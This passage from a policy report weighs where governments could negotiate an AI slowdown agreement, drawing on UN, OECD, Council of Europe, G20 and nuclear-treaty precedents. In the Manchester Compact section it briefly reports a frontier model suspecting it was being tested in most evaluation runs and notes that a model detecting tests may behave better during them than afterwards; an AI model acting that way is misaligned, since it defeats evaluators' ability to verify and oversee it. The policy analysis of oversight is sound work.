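| Africa | 13 | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria, Senegal |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Serbia, Belarus, Georgia |

*China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that a Chinese spokesman said in November that the organization had 38 founding members. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's land and population. They do not include India, any member of the European Union, or any of the seven founders of Pax Silica.

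The organisation hardly exists yet. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first state to ratify the agreement creating it, and that a spokesman promised China would now work to get it running. A council will make its decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. Its priorities are training and technology for developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and support for the UN. The first two priorities would spread AI faster. SESEC questions whether the organisation will produce real pluralism or simply lead its members to adopt Chinese standards.

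China describes this body as a supplement to the UN, and the founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. But if the UN began to discuss limits that China disliked, China could move the discussion to the Shanghai body, much as the United States and the European Union moved patent rules into bilateral trade deals.

### The American view

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." According to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), he argued that AI cannot lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative. On this view, a country gains control over AI by having good systems of its own, which American companies are willing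 to supply, and gains very little from a vote in a global body. Kratsios repeated the offer in the Security Council, telling allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share the benefits.

Some serious objections go beyond commercial interest. A body that could stop training runs would itself be a dangerous concentration of power, and at the UN its members would include governments that censor their citizens and would like AI to help them do it. The United States would also be giving influence over its most valuable industry to the General Assembly, where it can easily lose by a hundred votes. An American who expects AI to cure diseases soon would add that a badly designed limit could lead to many deaths.

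This argument applies much less to a narrow agreement on a few numbers in which the United States kept a veto. American policy has also changed before. The Biden administration sponsored the first Assembly resolution on AI and called the Security Council's second meeting on the subject. But the day before the 2026 session, Trump said the United States would reject efforts to control the technology. Oweke calls it "an extremely uphill task" to persuade Washington to let the UN be more than a forum for frank talk. While that policy lasts, no UN route can produce a slowdown agreement that covers American companies.

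### Autonomous weapons and landmines

The case for the UN can be tested against its record on an earlier AI problem, weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers booby traps and, since 1995, blinding lasers, among others. The members meet at the UN in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Russia has consistently opposed a new treaty.

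Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but twelve years of talks had not produced one by that autumn. The technology kept advancing during the talks. Kentaro Toyama, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Borenstein and Peltz that in August 2026 a Russian drone, apparently using AI, had chosen a target on its own and killed three Ukrainians.

Countries that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons also took the subject to the General Assembly, where nobody has a veto. In December 2024 it voted by 166 to 3 for further consultations in New York, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. A year later the United States also voted against a similar resolution. The votes showed what most governments wanted but did not change the policy of the states building the weapons.

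Negotiations on landmines began in the same convention but produced a ban outside it. In May 1996 the convention's members agreed on new restrictions that still allowed armies to use mines, and campaigners and several governments thought them far too weak. That October, at a meeting in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. Governments that supported a ban negotiated the text in Oslo, where two thirds of the participants could adopt it. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea and a long delay before the ban took effect. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew. In December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 states signed the treaty.

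Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states withdrew in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia. Even so, the countries that left the slow forum to negotiate the treaty achieved more than they would have by staying.

Leaving the UN to negotiate faster would work much less well for an AI slowdown than for a ban on landmines. Every army that gives up mines saves some lives, whatever other armies do, so even a partial ban helps. The pace of frontier AI depends on the fastest developers, so a treaty among 120 countries that have none of them would hardly affect it. A group that left the UN would have to include the United States and China.

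### Consensus, vetoes and delay

The UN General Assembly usually decides by consensus, but it can also vote, which critics of the UN often overlook. When India blocked the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, in a Geneva forum that worked by consensus, Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within weeks by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and thirty years later several of them, including the United States and China, have not. A slowdown agreement would do better to require ratification only by the few states that host frontier developers and let others join when ready. Voting does not remove the deeper problem with including every state. The Center on International Cooperation argues that the inclusiveness that gives the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance its legitimacy also makes it hard to agree on more than the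 lowest common denominator.

The Security Council veto held by the United States and China adds little difficulty to adopting an agreement, because a slowdown needs both countries' consent in any venue. The veto's drawbacks are that Russia could demand concessions in exchange for its vote, and that the Council could never punish either country for a breach.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained an answer to the second problem. Iran negotiated limits on its nuclear programme with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union, and the Council endorsed the deal. If a party complained of a serious breach, the UN's earlier sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto, which normally blocks enforcement, supported it. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in September 2025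 and the sanctions formally returned, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could likewise include chip restrictions that take effect automatically after a complaint. However, the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and the Council did nothing.

The hardest objection to answer is that the UN is slow. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted after the Security Council's 2025 debate that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams. The Council can act within days, as it did in September 2001, but only when its permanent members agree. Treaties negotiated through the General Assembly usually take years.

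The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, negotiated under the UN's environment programme, is the best precedent for speed. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987, but it took effect sixteen months later, and every UN member has since joined. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those that voted against, without a new round of ratification. In 1990 they turned a planned 50 per cent cut in the main chemicals into a complete phase-out by 2000. Each change still takes six months to come into force, by which time a threshold for AI training might need changing again.

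## The case for the OECD, the Council of Europe or the G20

Governments that want to avoid a long UN negotiation could negotiate a slowdown agreement in a smaller body that already works on AI. The OECD publishes AI principles and collects reports from AI developers. The Council of Europe has written a treaty on AI, and the G20 brings the American and Chinese governments together every year.

A new agency would spend its first years settling its budget, headquarters and voting rules. China's AI organisation, for example, is still not running more than a year after Li Qiang proposed it. The OECD already has several thousand staff in Paris, some of whom run a public database of AI incidents. Officials of the Council of Europe in Strasbourg have helped governments draft more than 200 treaties. The G20 has no staff of its own, but the country holding its presidency supplies them each year, and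 G20 ministers meet regularly.

Negotiators could also start from wording that governments have already accepted. If Jupille and colleagues are right that governments rarely look past an existing body that seems good enough, governments are more likely to use one of these three for an agreement than to create a new body. It is harder to judge whether any of the three would be good enough, because none has ever limited how fast a technology develops.

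### The OECD's principles and company reports

The OECD's members and six other countries adopted its AI principles in May 2019. Under the principles, AI should respect human rights and work reliably, and people should be accountable for what it does. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens undue harm. The principles are not binding and do not address the pace of AI development.

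The OECD's definition of an AI system has been influential. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty both use nearly the same words. A shared definition could help a slowdown agreement, since the United States and China do not use the same name for the subject of their dialogue.

Since 2025 the OECD has also collected reports from companies, because the G7 asked it to find out whether they were following the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. Its questionnaire covers how developers identify risks, test their models and protect them from theft. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published answers by April 2025, about eighteen months after the G7 finished the code.

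The staff could add questions fairly quickly, such as how much compute a company spends on automated AI research, or how long it waits before using a new model for that work. But companies choose whether to reply, and the OECD does not audit their answers. Political interest has also faded. The framework gained more data sources in May 2026, but that summer's G7 leaders' texts did not mention the process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

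The OECD can adopt decisions that bind its members. Under a 1981 decision on chemical safety, all member countries must accept a test done by OECD methods in any one of them. Several countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, later joined the arrangement. A similar decision could require participating countries to accept one another's tests of frontier models, which would save companies from repeating tests and give them a reason to support the system. The decision would not slow companies down unless governments also agreed on what should happen when a model failed.

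### How a proposed panel ended up at the OECD

In 2018, Canada and France proposed an AI panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The other G7 countries were willing to support it, except the United States, whose officials feared that it would slow innovation and duplicate the OECD's work.

The project went ahead in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with fifteen founding members and a secretariat at the OECD. Its experts would run practical projects and give advice, but would not write rules. The United States joined on those terms. Kratsios, then the US government's chief technology officer, presented the partnership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI. The partnership merged with the OECD's AI programme in 2024.

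Changing the forum brought the United States into a project it had blocked at the G7. But the body it joined could not regulate anyone and did not include China, and a slowdown agreement on those terms would achieve nothing.

### Peer review and the bribery convention

The OECD's best model for a slowdown agreement is its Anti-Bribery Convention, which makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials for business. The United States had banned the practice for its own companies in 1977. American firms complained that they were losing contracts to rivals who could still pay bribes and, in some countries, deduct them from tax. Washington spent years persuading other exporting countries to accept the same rule, and they signed the convention in December 1997. American AI companies now make much the same complaint about slowing down while competitors carry on.

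The convention has no court and no fines for governments. Its parties check one another in a working group:

1. Experts from two other countries examine a party's laws and send it detailed questions.
2. They visit, and interview prosecutors, judges, companies and journalists.
3. The whole working group discusses their draft. The country under review can argue but cannot block the findings.
4. The OECD publishes the report, and the country later has to explain what it has done about each recommendation.

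Britain came under this kind of pressure after its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems over sales to Saudi Arabia in December 2006. The government cited national security. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery sent examiners back for an extra visit, and in 2008 it published a report that criticised Britain's outdated bribery laws and warned that foreign partners might start to scrutinise British companies more closely. Parliament passed a much stricter law in 2010.

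Embarrassment worked because Britain cared about its reputation, and even then it took more than three years. An AI company could train several generations of models in that time. Reviewers of a slowdown agreement would also have to see inside companies, whereas the bribery examiners mostly study laws and court cases. Pressure from other members also has less effect on the strongest one. In February 2025 Trump paused enforcement of the 1977 law, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. Enforcement resumed that June under narrower guidelines.

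### What follows from China's absence

China belongs to neither the OECD nor its Anti-Bribery Convention. It made bribing foreign officials a crime in 2011, but no foreign examiners visit Beijing to check how many people it has prosecuted. If the OECD ran a slowdown agreement with its present members, American companies would be reviewed but their main rivals, in China, would not.

China can take part in OECD work without joining the organisation. The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and a month later the G20's leaders, including Xi, welcomed a set of principles drawn from them. China has also joined an OECD convention on exchanging tax information, and it took part as an equal in the talks on a global minimum tax.

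Those tax talks are the most encouraging precedent. The G20 gave the political mandate, the OECD's staff did the technical work, and any country that accepted the basic standards could join. In October 2021, 136 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax wherever they operate. As a penalty, if one country taxed a company below that rate, others could collect the difference.

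The United States never enacted the OECD's global minimum tax. In January 2025 Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States, and a year later the participating countries agreed to exempt American-based companies from its main rules. The other governments did not use the penalty they had prepared, partly because Washington had threatened to retaliate with its own taxes. Similar talks could produce an AI agreement that China accepts, but they could not make the United States comply.

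### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It was the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the European Union and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel but not China.

Parties must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed, and they must assess and reduce the risks of AI systems before and during use. Each government can apply the same rules to private companies or deal with them by other means. The article closest to a slowdown requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. But each party decides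 for itself, and the article covers uses of AI, not the training of stronger models.

The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the convention on the first day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and had not received them by the end of 2025. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but without ratification the signature does not oblige the Trump administration to carry out the treaty.

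The convention's exceptions make it a poor base for limits on AI development. It does not cover national defence. A party may also leave out activities that protect its national security interests, provided it respects international law and democratic processes. Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national security priority (Lawless, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026), so his government could place an entire frontier laboratory under the national security exception.

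The third exception receives less attention but would be a bigger problem for a slowdown agreement. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Recursive self-improvement would happen at that stage, inside a company, before customers see the model. A required 90-day wait before a company uses a new model for AI research would therefore fall outside the convention almost by definition.

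The parties to the Council of Europe's treaty could add an optional protocol that covers research, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did for stronger inspections. The protocol would apply mostly to countries that have no frontier developers. China could join only if every existing party agreed and the Council then invited it.

### Two treaties on cybercrime

The Council of Europe has already opened a treaty to countries that did not help write it. Its 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime commits parties to outlaw offences such as hacking and online fraud, and to help one another's police obtain electronic evidence. The United States, Canada and Japan helped write the convention and later joined it. Many countries in Latin America and Africa have also joined.

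Russia belonged to the Council of Europe at the time but never signed the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. It objected mainly to a clause that lets police in one country obtain data stored in another if a person with lawful authority over the data consents. Russia called this a violation of sovereignty. China and India objected that they had played no part in writing the treaty, and China wanted a global one from the UN.

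In December 2019 Russia and its supporters won a vote in the UN General Assembly to start work on a cybercrime treaty, by 79 to 60 with 33 abstentions. The United States and the EU voted against it but then joined the negotiations to shape the text. The Assembly adopted the treaty five years later.

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Council of Europe members, with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa | All UN members that chose to take part |
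| Opened for signature | November 2001 | October 2025 |
| Support | About 80 parties | About 70 signatures at the opening ceremony; needs 40 ratifications |
| China and Russia | Neither joined | Both signed |
| United States | Joined | Did not sign at the ceremony |
| Main complaint | Outsiders had no say; police may reach data abroad | Governments could use it to pursue critics and journalists |

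The UN treaty borrowed much of its wording from the Budapest Convention. The biggest difference is its wider duty to share evidence, which covers any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years. In some countries, criticising the government is such a crime.

The Western countries got a working cybercrime treaty about two decades before the UN could have given them one, which is a good reason to start in a small body. But the countries that had no part in writing it did not come to accept it as more countries joined. They waited, then used the UN to write a treaty that suited them better. Two cybercrime treaties can coexist because each helps police catch some criminals, whoever else has joined. If the United States belonged to one slowdown agreement and China to another, the two governments would not have agreed with each other to slow down.

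### Why the G20 looks more promising

The G20 avoids that problem because the United States and China both belong. The other main chip-making economies also take part, except Taiwan, with the Netherlands represented through the European Union. The group is also small enough for leaders to talk to one another.

The G20 can act fast in a crisis. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, G20 leaders met for the first time that November. At a second meeting, in London the following April, they created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system. By the end of 2010 they had endorsed Basel III, a set of rules requiring banks to hold more capital. The Financial Stability Board cannot give governments orders, and countries put the bank rules into law slowly and unevenly, but the United States and China both did so.

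Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, cites that episode and the safety rules that followed the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. It argues that lasting international regimes usually come out of disasters, and that an AI crisis could make cooperation possible where it now seems out of reach. This offers little reassurance to governments that fear losing control of AI, because the disaster might be one from which nobody could recover. The financial crisis also differed from the AI race in that no leader in 2009 thought having the weakest banks would give a country an advantage.

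Turobov (2025) analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none describes AI as a race or a competition. This is weak evidence of cooperation, since any member could strike out a hostile sentence. The Biden administration joined one of the declarations in that set a month after it imposed its chip controls on China.

The United States chairs the G20 in 2026 and has used the position to argue against international control. At a September meeting in North Carolina, it asked the other members to create no new institutions for governing AI, as The Next Web reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). Altman and Huang attended, and Musk joined by video. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. In the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using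 AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability.

The other G20 members can proceed without the United States, as they did in 2025, when it boycotted the Johannesburg summit and they adopted a declaration anyway. *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs, describes the outcome both as a sign of assertive leadership by developing countries and as evidence of how fragile agreement in the group has become. A declaration on development can do some good without an American signature, but a limit on frontier training would do very little without one.

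### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain has already tried to bring the United States and China together on AI outside the G20, at the AI Safety Summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. O'Sullivan (2023) wrote beforehand in *AI Safety Summit* that the meeting would focus on controlling risks from the most advanced systems. Both countries signed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not take up that spring's call for a six-month pause. The summit led to a regular scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chairs, and companies agreed to let governments test some models before release.

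The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to a commitment to stop. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level. This is in effect a conditional pause, but each company sets its own threshold and decides for itself whether a model has crossed it. China's government did not sign the ministers' statement at the same summit.

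Later summit hosts widened the subject and moved it away from safety. The Paris summit of February 2025 was about "action" and emphasised investment. Vice President JD Vance warned there against paralysing AI with regulation. China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was about "impact", meaning mostly the spread of AI's benefits. Kratsios rejected global governance there.

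Each summit's host chose its own theme and guests, and no permanent staff followed up on promises made at the previous summit. The summits' main lasting products are the scientific report and a group of national institutes that test AI models, of which Britain's is the best known.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States this month, after the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker", citing its relations with the EU, the United States and China, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. He hopes G20 leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" saying so at their summit in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία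 των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising an analysis by Politico, names Gordon Brown's 2009 diplomacy as the model.

A letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lay behind Burnham's speech. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies were handing over more of AI development to AI, while the ability to monitor those systems might weaken. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, gives some of the letter's evidence. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85 per cent of the institute's test runs.

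The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, is more cautious about the trend. It notes that people still set research priorities at AI companies, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails for the compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). All are useful, but none limits the pace of development, so a slowdown agreement would have to add to each.

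| Guardrail | What it promises | What a slowdown would need in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | A duty to stop if a developer cannot show this |
| Transparency | Developers disclose the risks they know about and report incidents quickly | Reports on unreleased models and on compute used for automated research |
| Independent verification | Outside experts can check that developers manage the risks | A right of entry, and inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing accept |
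| AI for good | The public can trust that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the wrong hands | Nothing, since this has little to do with pace |

The first guardrail would be extremely strict if governments took it literally. De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. A government that allowed only models that meet this standard would have to halt frontier development until somebody discovered such a method. Nobody in London is proposing this, and the G20 will probably agree on weaker wording. But negotiators who wanted a slowdown could achieve much of it by defining "control" as a test that a developer must pass before it trains a stronger model.

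Britain is well placed to help with the third guardrail. Lawless reports that the American counterpart of the AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries and promised details of new international standards before the Miami summit. Washington might accept experts from a British agency, but China would probably want its own experts working with them. The experts would also have to do more than test finished models, because a model that detects signs of a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

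Trump is the plan's most obvious obstacle. He has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a hoax, and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of the United States and China.

Timing is the other difficulty. Burnham himself acknowledged that the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit to act (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The UN's scientific panel estimated in July that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, agents will handle tasks three to eight times as large by the time G20 leaders meet in Britain, and only then would the compact start to influence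 national laws.

G20 ministers could agree on parts of an agreement sooner. Incident reporting would be easiest, because the United States and China have already promised each other a channel for it. Britain could also pass its own law first, as the United States did with bribery in 1977, and then ask others to match it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government will instead seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill.

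## The case for dividing the work among several bodies

Each venue considered so far lacks something a slowdown agreement needs. The United States and China could settle the limits, but they have no neutral inspectors. The chip-making countries can withhold hardware, though China has little reason to accept rules from a group led by the United States. The United Nations can include every country, but it usually takes years to reach an agreement. Rather than choose one venue, governments could give each body only the job it does well.

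In the fullest version of this idea, the United States and China agree on the limits privately. The countries that supply chips make their export licences conditional on the same limits. A technical agency counts chips and inspects data centres, and a treaty open to every state brings in the countries where developers might otherwise move. Work on all four parts can start at once, and the limits would bind the leading companies long before every country had ratified the treaty.

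The parts could also change at different speeds. A technical agency could revise a training threshold every few months while the treaty setting out members' basic duties stayed the same. If the universal treaty stalled, as the nuclear test ban has for thirty years, the limits on American and Chinese companies would still apply.

Taiwan is another reason to use more than one body. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it has had no seat at the United Nations since 1971, and China opposes its membership of international organisations. Taiwan still says it considers itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A chip-making agreement could include Taiwan in the same way, without anyone having to decide whether it is a state.

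### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty took shape

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but several other bodies had a part in it. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States submitted a draft to the disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1965, and the Soviet Union offered its own a month later. They disagreed mainly about a NATO plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with mixed crews, which would have included West Germans. The United States let the plan lapse, and in late 1966 the two governments privately agreed on the core of the treaty, under which nuclear powers would not hand over their weapons and other countries would not acquire any.

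They then had to persuade their allies. West Germany's chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained of nuclear complicity between the superpowers. Several Western European countries already accepted inspections by Euratom, the European nuclear authority, and did not want IAEA inspections to replace them. The identical drafts that Washington and Moscow submitted in August 1967 therefore left the article on inspections blank. In January 1968 the two governments filled it in with wording that let countries make agreements with the IAEA singly or as a group.

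The Geneva committee that negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty included eight countries from outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact. These countries secured much of what the treaty offers states without nuclear weapons. Mexico proposed binding articles on access to peaceful nuclear technology and on disarmament talks, and Sweden pressed for regular reviews of the treaty. The General Assembly debated the text for seven weeks in 1968 and obtained stronger wording on sharing technology before approving the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

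The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it. A committee at the IAEA then worked out the details of inspections, writing a model agreement in 1970 and 1971. The treaty also barred members from exporting certain nuclear equipment unless the buyer accepted inspections, but it did not list the equipment. A group of supplier states, chaired by the Swiss official Claude Zangger, published the list in 1974.

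The nuclear powers gained most from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1 January 1967 and sets no date by which they must disarm. India, which had sat on the Geneva committee that negotiated the treaty, objected that the duties were unequal. It abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on it, never joined, and tested a device in 1974. China, then outside the UN, denounced the treaty as a superpower scheme. China and France joined only in 1992. For other countries the treaty was better than nothing, because it gave them help with nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs.

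The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that rivals can write a text together and then get most of the world to accept it. It is much weaker evidence that rivals will restrain themselves, because it mostly restrained other countries. Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals in separate two-party treaties. The nuclear system as a whole therefore resembles the proposed division of work for AI more closely than the Non-Proliferation Treaty alone does.

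| Job | Nuclear version | Start | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | IAEA | 1957 | A technical agency |
| Admitting everyone else | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | A treaty open to all states |
| Limits on the leading powers | American–Soviet arms treaties | 1972 | A US–China agreement |
| Control of supplies | Zangger's committee, then the Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Common licensing rules among chip-making states |

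The inspection agency existed before the rest of the system, and AI negotiators have no equivalent to rely on. The system also took seventeen years to assemble, and a plan for AI would have to build its parts at the same time.

### Who starts, who joins and who runs it

Published plans for limiting AI mostly agree that the United States and China must take part from the start, but differ more about who should run the agreement. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. The draft bans training runs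 above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

Under this draft, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, so each can block any decision. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors permitted training and proposes new thresholds. In an emergency its director-general can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Changes to the ozone treaty, by comparison, take six months.

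Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join later, partly because of the two powers' influence and partly because the draft would deny large numbers of AI chips to countries that stay out. New members would have little say. A training run above 10²² operations in any member country would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and the Council could amend the agreement without the other members' consent. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty is less lopsided, since an amendment to it needs a majority of all the parties and binds only those that ratify it.

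MIRI's earlier proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was more centralised and relied on a strong international authority to do most of the checking. In the November 2025 version, American and Chinese intelligence services run their own verification, and the technical body must pass on everything it learns. Scher and colleagues expect that in practice separate agreements would cover different parts of their draft, as happened with nuclear weapons.

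MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the draft agreement at the end of a sequence of steps. The two governments first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. Next they test ways of verifying limits, before signing the agreement and bringing in other countries. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 resembles an early part of this sequence, but neither government has promised advance notice of training runs.

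Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a wider start, with China and all the NATO countries signing. That would include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but not Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. Finke is mainly concerned with how the limits should end. He surveyed eight earlier treaties or groups of treaties and found none that spelled out the conditions under which it would end altogether. He recommends a limit for a fixed period and a new organisation, founded at the start, to decide during that period what developers must show before governments relax the limit. The organisation could do this slowly while others enforce the limit.

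The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Lifland's estimates, also gives the United States and China the leading role. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group recommends a deal among all the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

Building a new inspectorate would take time that the parties may not have. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes relying on the national AI safety institutes instead. Together they would oversee training above a compute threshold and could pause a project whose risks were unacceptable. The institutes already employ people who know how to test models. But each belongs to a government, and it is hard to imagine the US government letting a foreign institute halt an American company's training run without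 a separate political agreement.

Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, thinks that limits on AI will fail unless they are global, but wants the leading developers to agree first on what the limits are and how to verify them. He cites a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that developers stop at common capability limits until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Companies could probably write such a standard faster than diplomats, but they would have an interest in setting it just above the capabilities of their next model, so governments would need their own experts to check it.

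Countries without frontier developers would need a reason to join. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by CyberScoop, suggests controlling chips and licensing the data centres that train powerful models, then giving countries that accept the rules easier access to those models for peaceful work. The IAEA offers a similar exchange. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency both promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons.

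*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a joint report by the Centre for Future Generations and five other institutions, gives some support for assigning tasks to different levels of governance. It finds strong advantages in international coordination on testing models, monitoring incidents and overseeing companies that rent out compute, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution. That fits a plan in which a few supplier states handle it. However, the report concerns AI governance in general, and under a slowdown agreement one careless supplier could do much more harm than it does now.

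### Clauses that connect separate agreements

Separate bodies can easily adopt contradictory rules, and several kinds of clause reduce the risk. The simplest is a common definition, which all the agreements adopt by reference so that a change in one place changes them all. Without one, two bodies could apply the same cap on training differently. Developers can train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and an 8-bit operation does roughly half as much work as a 16-bit one. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ operations and a company trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations. A body that counts every operation would find the run 50 per cent over the cap, while a body that converts to 16-bit equivalents would count 0.75 × 10²⁴ and allow it. Scher and colleagues deal with this by using whichever count is higher.

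A second clause would make one body's inspection results valid for the others. A Dutch or Taiwanese official deciding on an export licence could then rely on the technical agency's certificate, and a data centre would not have to admit a new inspection team for each agreement. The nuclear suppliers already do this by making reactor sales depend on IAEA inspections. However, a mistake by the agency would affect every body that relied on it.

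Accession terms set who may join, on what conditions and with whose approval. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is open to every state, but its 1967 cut-off meant that no country could enter as a nuclear power by testing a bomb later. A slowdown agreement could likewise use a past date to set each member's chip allowance, so that governments would not hurry to build data centres before signing. Latecomers would resent this, as India resented the 1967 cut-off, and the parties might have to reserve some capacity for them. The MIRI draft has no article on accession.

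Non-circumvention clauses stop members from doing abroad, or through somebody else, what they have given up at home. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979, which never took effect, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from evading its limits through other states. Some NATO allies worried that the clause would prevent the United States from sharing missile technology with them. For AI, the clause would have to cover an American company that rents chips in the Gulf, or a Chinese one that trains in Malaysia. A ban on large training runs within a country's borders would leave both companies free to continue, so the clause would need to apply to companies as well as territory.

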